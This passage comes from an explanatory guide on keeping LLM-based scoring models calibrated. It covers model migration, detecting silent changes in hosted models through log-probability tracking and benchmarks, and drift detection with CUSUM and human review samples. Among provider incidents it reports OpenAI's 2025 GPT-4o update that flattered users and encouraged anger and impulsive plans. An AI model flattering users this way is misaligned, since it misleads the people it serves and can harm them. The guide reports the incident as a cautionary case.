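3. **Recalibrate.** It revises the prompt, or refits the score mapping, using a separate batch of human-scored replies. It then reruns the reference set, which it has kept out of the tuning.
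4. **Reset the threshold.** Using the separate batch again, the company works out how many bad replies each possible threshold would catch and how many replies it would send to people. It does this last because every change to the prompt or mapping can move the scores.
5. **Run both models in parallel.** For two weeks both score every live reply, but only the old model's scores trigger action. Reviewers read the replies that just one model would send to a person, plus a random sample of the rest, since the models may share some mistakes.
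6. **Switch.** The company changes the model, prompt, mapping and threshold together and marks the date on its charts. It leaves a few weeks before the closing date, because after that it can't go back.

The item-by-item comparison makes it easier to tell a real change from luck. Yang and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks only at the items on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good at catching bad replies, the 16 on which they differ would tend to split evenly. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 3 is

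p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3)] / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.02

where C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from 16. The new model is therefore probably worse with the old prompt. A high p-value wouldn't show that the models were interchangeable, though. If each had caught 20 bad replies that the other missed, the test would find no difference, but the company would be sending different replies to people.

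The parallel run also helps readers of the company's reports. If the average score rises by 0.2 in the week of the switch, the company can check whether the new model scored the same replies 0.2 higher than the old one during the parallel run.

Verint's procedure covers the earlier step of choosing a successor. Casey and colleagues ruled out models that were too expensive, unavailable in some regions or unable to follow the format, then compared the rest with Claude 3 Haiku. Another language model marked the answers, and three people graded a sample of 146 to measure how often it was wrong. They had to drop one group of 25 from the sample because it contained too few wrong answers to be useful. The final comparison gives a range for each difference between models that accounts for both the marker's errors and the small samples.

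Casey and colleagues say that people need to grade a test set only once and can reuse those grades for other models. The error rates measured for the marking model don't stay valid as long. Verint used Claude Sonnet 4 for the marking, and Anthropic retired that model from its own platform on 15 June 2026. A company that uses one hosted model to choose the replacement for another needs to track both models' retirement dates.

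### The work for each kind of calibration

| What the operator relies on | What it can keep | What it has to do for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring prompt | The text, and often much of its effect | Test and revise the prompt, then reset the threshold |
| Fine-tune or soft prompt | The human-scored training items | Train again on a model that permits it, then test and reset the threshold |
| Score mapping | The human scores | Score the same items with the new model, refit the mapping and reset the threshold |
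| Self-hosted weights | The whole scoring system | Nothing until the operator chooses to upgrade |

A prompt's main advantage is that it is quick to revise. If the old wording still works, the operator may only have to move the threshold. A score mapping always needs refitting, but this is even quicker than revising a prompt. Redoing a fine-tune takes the most work, though less than it did originally if the operator has kept the training items. In all three cases the human scores are the part worth protecting, and they stay useful as long as the reviewers' standard and the kinds of reply stay the same.

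An operator with its own copy of the weights can also keep the old model for comparison after an upgrade, which a hosted customer can't do. But the operator may stay with a poor scorer because nothing forces it to look for a better one. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the gap between the scores of sound and flawed proposals was 1.0 standard deviation with Gemma 3 and 3.9 with Gemma 4. An operator that had kept Gemma 3 to avoid recalibrating would have missed that improvement.

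## Whether hosted models change without notice, and how a customer can tell

Providers tell customers when a model will be retired, but they can update a model without warning, and a fault they haven't noticed can also change its output. Suppose the customer-service company has finished its migration and its software now requests a fixed snapshot, which the company has tested on its 300 human-scored replies. One view is that the test result holds until the snapshot is retired, because the provider has promised not to change the snapshot. Others would say the company has to keep checking, because that promise covers only part of what determines a score.

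*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) quotes what three providers promise about changes to their models. Anthropic says it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but that the system around the model can change, including the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and picks each token. OpenAI says snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

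Customers have no direct way to check whether a hosted model has changed. Arnob cites an August 2026 study of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host other companies' models. None of them published information that would let an outsider verify which model was answering.

### The fall in GPT-4's accuracy in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in March 2023 to 51.1% in June. They compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so the result doesn't show that a snapshot changes after release. A customer who had set their application to use the March snapshot could still use it in June.

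The fall in accuracy also exaggerates how much ability GPT-4 had lost. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were prime, and the June version called nearly 99% of them all composite, which guarantees accuracy near 50%. It had largely stopped reasoning before it answered, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Critics replied that a model can have an ability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. That is a fair point, but an operator's scores all come from one particular prompt, so a change in how the model responds to that prompt can still change the scores.

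*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found sudden jumps with stable periods between them. On a reading test, for example, its score fell from 58.1 in March to 48.2 in April. *ChatLog* suggests that OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to a new version, which would explain the jumps even if no fixed snapshot changed.

### Retrained models, edited prompts and serving faults

Providers have since explained several incidents in which users noticed that a model had got worse. Some of the causes can affect even a company that calls a fixed snapshot through the API.

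In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a retrained GPT-4o that flattered them and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company didn't announce the update proactively because it expected the difference to be subtle. It finished the release on 25 April and began restoring the old version on 28 April. The model kept the same name although its weights had changed. This happened in ChatGPT, where OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the company's account doesn't mention any change to the dated snapshots.

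OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced another update in August that kept the model's name. DataNorth AI's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* notes that OpenAI did not announce a matching update to the API.

Anthropic's incidents in spring 2026 came from the product around the model. Claude Code, its programming assistant, sends the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, along with settings such as how much effort to spend on reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

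- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium.
- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt line that limited most final answers to 100 words. One evaluation later linked this line to a 3% drop in quality.

None of these affected the API, where customers send their own instructions and can set the effort. Some users had gathered good evidence of the decline. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model was reasoning less and editing code before researching the problem. Those symptoms were close to the ones Anthropic later explained.

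Anthropic's API returned worse answers in August and September 2025, and the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this only to faults in the serving system. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai characters appeared in English answers.

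The remaining fault sometimes excluded the most probable token, which is especially bad for a scoring model. Suppose the model gives the refund reply a 2 with 90% probability, a 3 with 8%, and the other scores with 2% between them. If the fault excluded the 2, the model would return a 3 four times out of five, and nobody would read the reply. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, but a scoring model that returns a single digit writes no later text in which to recover.

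The routing fault also affected customers differently depending on where they bought the model. At its peak it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, but always less than 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) linked to the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

A safety classifier, which screens requests, can also change the results while the weights stay the same. After Claude Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July 2026, its result on one debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9. According to *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026), only three of the twelve tasks had reached the model. A new classifier had sent the other nine to a different model because they seemed related to security, and the benchmark gave each of those a zero. A classifier like this could also send a customer's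 message about a hacked account to be scored by a model that nobody had calibrated.

Providers also have good reasons to keep changing their serving systems. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes continuous work on routing, reusing earlier computations and the code that performs the model's calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of that code. OpenAI intends these changes to cut costs without making the answers worse, and it has built tools to verify the new code. Mistakes are still possible, as when Anthropic's token-selection fault surfaced after a rewrite meant to make the selection more precise.

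No provider admitted to changing the weights behind a fixed API snapshot in any of these incidents. The 2025 faults still refute the strongest form of the test-once view, because a customer could have requested the same snapshot throughout August and received worse answers at the end of the month.

### Log-probability tracking, step by step

Scores vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so a few repeated scores are weak evidence of a change. If the model's chance of giving a borderline reply a 3 rises from 60% to 65%, the company would need about 1,500 runs before the change and 1,500 after it to detect the rise reliably by counting scores. Log probabilities give the model's chances directly, though they also vary slightly from one request to the next.

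Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turn this into a cheap test:

1. The customer sends a fixed prompt, the single letter "x". It asks for one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
2. It collects ten responses, then ten more at a later date. The values vary a little because the provider processes many customers' requests together and on different machines.
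3. If a token is missing from one response's list, the customer fills in the lowest log probability on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
4. It averages each token's log probability within each batch and compares the averages.
5. It mixes the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten and repeats the comparison. It does this many times.

The statistic in step 4 is the average difference over all n tokens:

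S = (1/n) Σ |average before − average after|

Suppose three tokens average −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in January, and −0.26, −1.95 and −3.26 in June. The differences are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.24, so S is 0.15. If nothing had changed, it wouldn't matter which responses came from January, and random splits would often produce an S that large. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S of at least 0.15. If only 4 of 1,000 do, p is 0.004, and the company can conclude that something has changed.

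### Model equality testing and the cost of each method

Customers can also compare the text that a model returns, which requires no log probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a method for this called model equality testing. In the version that Chauvin and colleagues tried, each batch contains ten answers to each of 25 prompts, with 50 tokens per answer. The test compares answers position by position:

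D = similarity within batch 1 + similarity within batch 2 − 2 × similarity between the batches

If two answers from the same batch match at 60% of positions on average, and two from different batches match at 52%, D is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.52, or 0.16. An unchanged model would give a value near 0.

For a scoring model that returns a single digit, D is the sum of the squared changes in how often each score appears. If a reply used to get a 3 on 60% of runs and a 2 on the rest, and now gets each score half the time, D is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. The test then uses no more information than a count of the scores, so it also needs many runs to detect a small change.

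To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They also included a simple benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. AUC here is the chance that a method's statistic is higher when the method compares a model with an altered copy than when it compares the model with itself.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
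|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs use GPT-4.1's prices. Tracking is clearly the cheapest method, but its lead in detection over the algebra questions could be chance because the intervals overlap. Its advantage was greatest for small alterations. Tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights were removed, while the algebra questions needed about 6% removed and model equality testing needed half of them removed. All three methods detected LoRA fine-tuning poorly, which changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does.

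The winning method's inventors also designed this test, and the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters. A customer who is mainly worried that a provider has switched to a much weaker model may not need such a sensitive method.

### 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Because tracking costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could run it hourly for more than four months on 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. An hourly permutation test at a 1% significance level would raise about 88 false alarms a year on an unchanged endpoint, so they used a stricter rule. They compared each 24 responses with the next 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so smaller changes went unflagged.

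Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models. The closed models with suspected changes included GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure platform and xAI's Grok 4. The Azure model's name had no date, so Microsoft may simply have switched it to a newer version.

OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had no flagged changes. This supports the test-once view, but the observations total only 6.9 endpoint-years, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year, at 95% confidence. The rate across all providers was 0.86.

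No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one flagged change, on a model hosted by Chutes, was probably trivial, because only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same.

Operators who rent an open-weight model from a host have the strongest reason to check it continuously. The weights are public, but the host chooses the hardware and software and may compress the weights to save money. An operator gets the stability of open weights only if it runs the model itself or can check what the host is running.

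### What tracking can miss

Many customers can't use log-probability tracking. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned log probabilities. A provider can also make tracking harder. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter now had to ask for at least 16 output tokens, although OpenAI's own API still accepted one. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompt, the letter "x", and return stored values.

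Intermittent faults are hard to catch. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, 24 hourly requests would have about an 18% chance of encountering it at least once, and one odd response would barely move the average. A prompt of "x" wouldn't trigger a classifier that reroutes messages about security. A fault in how the next token is picked might leave the reported probabilities unchanged.

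An operator could reduce some of these gaps by sending its own scoring prompt with a few borderline replies and tracking the probability of each score. In the tests on altered models, prompts of up to 33 tokens worked about as well as the single letter "x", or slightly better. A full scoring prompt would cost more per request, but a shift in its results would be more relevant to the operator than a shift in the response to "x".

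Customers can also use a simpler method that requires no statistics. OpenAI can return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the serving configuration, and advises customers to monitor it for changes. They have to trust OpenAI to update the code whenever something relevant changes.

### Daily public benchmarks

Some researchers and hobbyists publish daily test results, which lets operators look for changes without running their own tests. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) uses about a hundred short tasks, such as decoding a word or counting the clothes in a photograph. A complete run costs up to $50. It tests most of its 16 models daily, but five of the more expensive ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, less often to save money. An earlier project, DailyBench, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

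Between 17 and 31 August 2026, every model's GardenBench result rose and fell, often enough to change the rankings, but none had a consistent trend. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release. But each model gets only one attempt at each task on a given day, so the results can't separate a changed model from ordinary variation. DeepSeek's two models varied most, but they took only the 35 text tasks, and one changed answer could move a model's overall result by 2 to 5 points.

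A model's accuracy can vary by several points between runs even when the model hasn't changed. Arnob ran the same small model ten times in one day on 150 mathematics problems, and its accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 10 differed by at least 3 points. A paired test, which compares the runs problem by problem, correctly found no significant difference in any of those 10.

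GPT-5.6 Sol's result on GardenBench fell slightly between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI reported on X that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests that the change could have caused the fall, but a slight fall over one day could easily be chance.

LiveNerf is better suited to detecting small changes in a hosted model. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 each of 2,336 questions four times. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, and such questions reveal little about small changes. LiveNerf therefore uses 78 questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, repeats them every day and compares ten-day averages.

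Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. These differences are well within the margin of error, so LiveNerf detected no decline. But it could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more. The project began two and a half days after the model's release, so it would also have missed any earlier change.

NinjaHawk also made deliberate changes to see whether the test would detect them. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3, which was too small a difference to tell the two models apart reliably. Answer length was a much clearer signal. Opus 5 used 23% fewer tokens, and lowering the effort setting from high to medium cut tokens by 26%. The lower effort setting reduced accuracy by only 4.2 points, which was close to the margin of error.

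Providers normally report token counts for billing, so an operator can watch them without log probabilities or extra requests. A sudden fall could mean the model is reasoning less before it scores. The signal is useless if the model returns a digit without any reasoning, and longer customer conversations could also change the count.

Comparing several models helps rule out a problem with the benchmark. Fronset's *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved* describes a task on which several models' scores fell by an identical 0.07 points. Unrelated companies are unlikely to have made changes that lowered scores by exactly the same amount, so the cause was probably the task or its grading. If one model's scores fall on many tasks while the other models' scores hold steady, that model is more likely to be the cause.

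### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A detected change may have no effect on the operator's scores. If a serving update moves a reply's chance of a 3 from 97% to 96%, a sensitive tracker might raise an alarm, but the company would send almost the same replies to people. Scores on a public benchmark could also stay the same while the model became more lenient towards unanswered questions. The company has to rerun its own human-scored items to find out whether its scores have changed.

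The dispute is therefore about how often fixed snapshots change and how often those changes alter decisions. There is little evidence on the first question for the leading closed models, and none of these studies measured the second. Researchers could measure both by running a scoring prompt on the same few hundred items every day for a year, with several runs per item, on at least 30 fixed snapshots from different providers. They would record log probabilities where available and count how many items crossed the threshold.

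They would also need a model on their own machines, with its weights and software frozen, to show how much the results vary when nothing changes. Making some deliberate changes, such as lowering the effort setting, would show what the test can detect. Providers could help by keeping dated logs of their serving changes and releasing them at the end of the year, so that nobody could adjust the logs to fit the results.

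If none of the 30 snapshots had a change large enough to alter decisions, the true rate of such changes would probably be below one per snapshot every ten years. Testing once would then be reasonable for most operators, at least with the providers in the study. If even three or four snapshots had such a change, a company that scores thousands of replies a week would have good reason to keep checking, since a year of checks would cost little compared with the bad replies it might otherwise miss.

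## Detecting drift in the scores, and when to recalibrate

The customer-service company can keep checking its scoring model by watching three signals: the model's scores on live replies, its new scores on the reference set, and its agreement with reviewers on a fresh sample of current replies.

Live scores require nothing extra and cover every reply, so a change often appears there first. But they don't identify its cause, and they can hold steady while both the chatbot and the scoring model change. If the replies get 0.2 points worse in the same month that the scoring model starts scoring replies of the same quality 0.2 points higher, the average stays the same.

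Rescoring the reference set isolates changes in the scoring model and takes none of the reviewers' time. However, a set collected in January contains no complaints about a product launched in May, so rescoring it can't show whether the model scores those complaints badly.

Fresh human scores are the only direct evidence that the calibration still works on current replies, but they are the slowest and most expensive of the three signals. A fall in agreement between the human scores and the model's scores can have several causes, which the company can narrow down by comparing all three signals.

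| Live scores | Reference set | Agreement with reviewers | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Steady | Steady | The replies have improved or worsened | Investigate the chatbot and leave the calibration alone |
| Change | Changes | Falls | The scoring model or its prompt has changed | Check the log of edits, then undo the edit or recalibrate |
| Steady | Changes | Falls | The scoring model has changed, and a change in the replies hides it | Do the same, and investigate the chatbot too |
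| Steady | Changes | Steady | Chance, or a change that affects only older kinds of reply | Rescore the set and read the replies whose scores changed |
| Change or steady | Steady | Falls | New kinds of reply, or a change in the reviewers' standard | Ask the reviewers to rescore some old replies |

"Steady" means only that the company found no change, perhaps because it scored too few replies to detect one. Two causes can also overlap, so if a provider updates the model in the week of a product launch, undoing the update's effect may restore only part of the lost agreement.

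### Target's watch on live scores

Target has built a drift module into the system that scores its product recommendations every four hours. According to Nesen and colleagues, the module records the average score and the alert rate (the share of recommendations scoring 3 or lower) for each kind of recommendation, then makes two comparisons.

| Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|
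| Current run with the last 7 days | Average down 1.5 points, or alert rate up 15 percentage points | Down 2.5 points, or up 25 |
| Last 7 days with the last 30 days | Average down 1.0 point, or alert rate up 10 percentage points | Down 2.0 points, or up 20 |

A sudden rise of 2 points also triggers an alert, because a rise that large is more likely to come from faulty data than from a real improvement. The module sends no drift alerts until it has three days of history.

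Target's staff chose these limits by judgement, and Nesen and colleagues haven't yet measured how quickly the module detects a problem or how often it raises a false alarm. The limits do seem suited to catching large failures. One part of the site filled gaps in its recommendations with unrelated products, such as an adult horror novel next to a children's board book. Its average score was 4.68 and its alert rate was 41.6%, compared with 6.93 and 9.8% for the corrected version. A sudden fault of that size would trigger a critical alert.

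A slow decline could go unnoticed for longer. If scores fall steadily, the 7-day average matches the level about 3.5 days ago and the 30-day average matches the level about 15 days ago. The two averages therefore differ by 11.5 days of decline, so scores must fall by about 0.09 points a day, or 2.6 points a month, to trigger a warning. Comparing with a fixed period, such as the first month after calibration, would avoid this problem because the baseline wouldn't fall along with the scores.

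The module is also poor at detecting leniency. Apart from the alert for a 2-point jump, it checks only for lower scores and more alerts, but a scoring model that becomes more lenient produces higher scores and fewer alerts. When Target changed its own prompt for o3, the model missed more bad recommendations, but the alert rate fell by less than 4 points. Nesen and colleagues intend the module to work alongside periodic rescoring of a fixed set, which could detect a change like this.

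### Noise and sample size on the reference set

To recognise drift, the company first needs to know how much the scores vary without it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small GPT models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between repeated scores for the same question accounted for 44.7% of the total variance. In *Rating Roulette*, the most consistent model gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of items from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations.

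Average scores are much steadier than individual ones, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which was narrow enough to tell strong systems from weak ones but about as wide as the gap between systems ranked next to each other.

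The company can measure the noise in its scores by scoring the reference set ten times in one day. Setting the temperature to 0, where the provider allows it, reduces the noise but may not remove it. When Arnob used this setting for the mathematics test, the range of accuracy over five runs narrowed to 0.67 points, but the answer to one problem still changed. At the higher temperature, a single run of 150 problems could reliably detect only a change of about 8 points. Five repeats lowered that to 3.6 points, and using 500 problems with ten repeats lowered it to 1.4.

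For scores on a scale, the company should subtract each reply's old score from its new one and average the differences. This pairing prevents easy and hard replies from adding to the noise. The smallest average shift it can reliably detect is then

detectable shift = 2.8 × spread of the differences / √(number of replies)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (the test's power). If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, 100 replies are enough to detect a shift of about 0.17 points. Detecting a shift half that size takes 400 replies.

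Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this approach on essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. Five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed average shifts of 19 to 133 points. Rescoring 20 essays with both models detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 essays. The comparisons were all between openly different models, so a silent update to a single snapshot might cause a smaller shift and need more essays to detect.

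Detecting drift depends on the choice of measure as well as the number of items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, yet its correlation with human scores was slightly higher (0.53 against 0.51). An operator who monitored only correlation would have seen a small improvement. Weighted kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but a test based on it detected the change only 77% of the time with 20 essays. Kappa also doesn't show whether the new model is harsher or more lenient, which the operator needs to know to correct the scores.

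An average can still hide changes that cancel out. If 30 replies gain a point and 30 lose one, the average stays the same, but different replies may go to people. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose recording the share of items whose outcome differs between two versions of a system. For the company, this is the share of reference replies that cross the threshold. Some replies will cross it between two runs of an unchanged model, so the company has to compare this share with its usual level. Abbas and colleagues also recommend reading the items that changed, since some of the new outcomes may be better.

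### Weekly checks with CUSUM

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If the company ran a separate test every week, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Checking continuously also raises the false-alarm rate. Li simulated the common practice of repeating a test after every new reference score, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

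A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total gets too large:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is this week's average score on the reference set and μ is the normal average. The allowance k is usually half the shift the company wants to detect. Subtracting k every week, and never letting the total fall below 0, stops ordinary variation from building up. The alarm sounds when C_t exceeds a limit h. A second total, with μ − x_t in place of x_t − μ, tracks falls in the score.

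*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form of such rules, in which the operator sets the limit based on how often it can tolerate a false alarm. Suppose the company's normal average, calculated from several runs in January, is 4.10, and weekly averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. To detect a lasting rise of 0.05, the company sets k to 0.025 and h to 0.20.

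| Week | Average score | Change before the floor of 0 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.06 | −0.065 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.19 | +0.065 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 4.15 | +0.025 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 4.18 | +0.055 | 0.145 |
| 6 | 4.13 | +0.005 | 0.150 |
| 7 | 4.19 | +0.065 | 0.215 (alarm) |

No week is more than two standard deviations from normal, so separate weekly tests would have found nothing. With these settings and both totals running, there is a false alarm about once every 168 weeks if the model hasn't changed and the weekly averages are independent and normally distributed. A lasting shift of 0.05 takes about eight weeks to detect on average, and one of 0.15 takes about two.

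Li prefers a method based on betting. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the gap between the model's scores and the human scores has changed. To test whether the model has become harsher, each rescored item multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (normal gap − current gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If nothing has changed, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This holds however often the operator looks. With five scoring criteria and a bet in each direction, Li ran ten such bets, so the total chance of a false alarm was at most 10%.

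Li compared betting with the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On chatbot answers, betting detected the replacement in 97% of runs and Page–Hinkley in 8%. On summaries, the figures were 83% and 40%. However, Li compared each rescored item with the average gap for the whole set instead of with its own earlier score, so differences between items added noise. A company that compares each reply's new score with its earlier one removes much of that noise, and CUSUM may then be good enough.

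An operator that checks the reference set too slowly can also attribute drift to the wrong cause. Li made the scoring model harsher in simulated streams and ran one alarm on the live scores and another on the reference set. With 200 reference items and one rescoring for every five live items, the system correctly attributed the change to the scoring model in all 60 runs. With 50 reference items and one rescoring for every 20 live items, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs, because the live alarm sounded about 300 items before the reference alarm. The company can avoid this mistake by rescoring its whole reference set as soon as live scores trigger an alarm, before anyone changes the chatbot.

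### How many fresh human scores it takes

Agreement on current replies is harder to monitor because every period brings different replies. To detect a change in agreement from p₁ to p₂, the number of replies that reviewers must score in each period is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Detecting a fall from 85% to 80% with 80% power takes about 900 replies per period. On the reference set, where the replies are the same each time, the number is smaller. If 9% of the model's verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, about 400 replies would be enough.

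Netflix collects about 300 new human-rated messages a week during its tests. A company with samples of that size could reliably detect a fall from 85% to about 76% between one week and the next, but would need to combine three weeks of samples to detect a fall to 80%. The share of bad replies that the model catches is even harder to estimate precisely. If 14% of replies are bad, a random sample of 300 contains about 42 of them, and an estimate that the model catches 70% of those has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The company would do better to sample extra replies with low or borderline scores and weight the results to match live traffic. It still has to include some high-scoring replies, because the failures that the model misses are among them.

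Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix chooses its weekly sample. It takes fixed proportions of messages that the scoring model passed at once, passed after a revision, or rejected for good, and favours newer titles, where they expect drift to appear first. At least three people rate each message, and the majority verdict becomes the standard. For each measure of agreement, the scoring model triggers an alert if

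model's result < average rater's result − 2 × spread of the raters' results

The limit therefore loosens when a week's messages are hard for people too, which is sensible if the difficulty comes from the messages. It also loosens when the raters become careless, so the scoring model could get worse without triggering an alert. With only three raters, the estimated spread can change a lot from week to week. The scoring model stayed within the limit on every measure throughout a five-week test, including on new titles. This is encouraging, but five weeks is too short to show how well the check works over a year of new programmes.

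### When the reviewers change their standard

Disagreement can also grow because the reviewers have changed their criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners were asked to build automatic checks for a language model that extracted well-known names from tweets. They graded the model's answers as good or bad while choosing criteria, and five changed their criteria as they went along.

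Some participants added criteria after seeing new kinds of mistake, while others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One participant twice graded an answer as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad.

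The sessions lasted little more than an hour, so the participants may simply have been learning the task. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that more time might not have settled their criteria, because they were adapting those criteria to the answers they saw. Teachers do something similar when they adjust a marking scheme as they find common errors. The company's reviewers already have a refund policy and a written rubric, so their standard will probably change more slowly, though a new chatbot with unfamiliar faults could still shift it.

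To check whether the reviewers' standard has changed, the company can mix 50 or 100 old reference replies into their normal work without showing the earlier scores. If the reviewers score the old replies differently, their standard has probably changed. If they give the same scores but disagree with the model on current replies, the disagreement more likely comes from new kinds of reply. It helps to include some of the original reviewers, since a new team may score differently from the old one even if no individual has changed.

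The company shouldn't automatically recalibrate to match the new standard. Reviewers who read hundreds of incomplete refund replies may start to accept them, much as the two participants relaxed their rule about proper nouns. Recalibrating to match those reviewers would lower the standard because the chatbot was poor. Somebody responsible for the policy has to decide whether the new standard is better or the reviewers have just got used to incomplete replies.

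If the revised standard is an improvement, the reference set needs new human scores too. Otherwise the company will be checking its model against a standard it no longer uses. Keeping the old human scores as well lets an operator separate the effect of the revision from any change in the model.

### Retuning the prompt after a shift

Kleinkop and colleagues tested how well repeated prompt optimisation repairs a scoring model after the incoming items change. Their system, PromptOps, decides when to run an optimiser, which one to use, which human-scored items to give it and how to update the prompt. They fed it streams of 500 messages from e-commerce chats and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after item 214. PromptOps ran its optimiser on a fixed schedule, after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

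The results for one rubric optimiser with GPT-5.4-nano show how quickly an improvement can reverse. The table gives median errors on a 5-point scale for two of the study's three kinds of stream, Low–First and Split.

| Items | Low–First: error | Compared with the untuned prompt | Split: error | Compared with the untuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 0.37 | 58% better | 0.36 | 55% better |
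| 215–265, just after the shift | 0.66 | 12% worse | 1.10 | 78% worse |
| 266–417, after one more optimisation | 0.69 | 11% better | 1.33 | 106% worse |
| 418–500, after another | 0.52 | 25% better | 0.44 | 36% better |

Part of the reversal on the Low–First streams occurred because the untuned prompt improved. The medians imply that its error fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 at the shift, because the new items happened to suit it better. On the Split streams, the damage was large enough that the tuned prompt did 6% worse than the untuned prompt over all 500 items. On the third kind of stream, the optimiser's advantage grew after the shift.

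The way PromptOps chose its data may explain the slow recovery. The optimiser wrote new rubrics using items that had arrived since its last run, then compared them on the items from the run before. At item 265, it therefore chose between rubrics by how well they scored items 96 to 163, all from before the shift. The comparison didn't include any items from after the shift until item 417.

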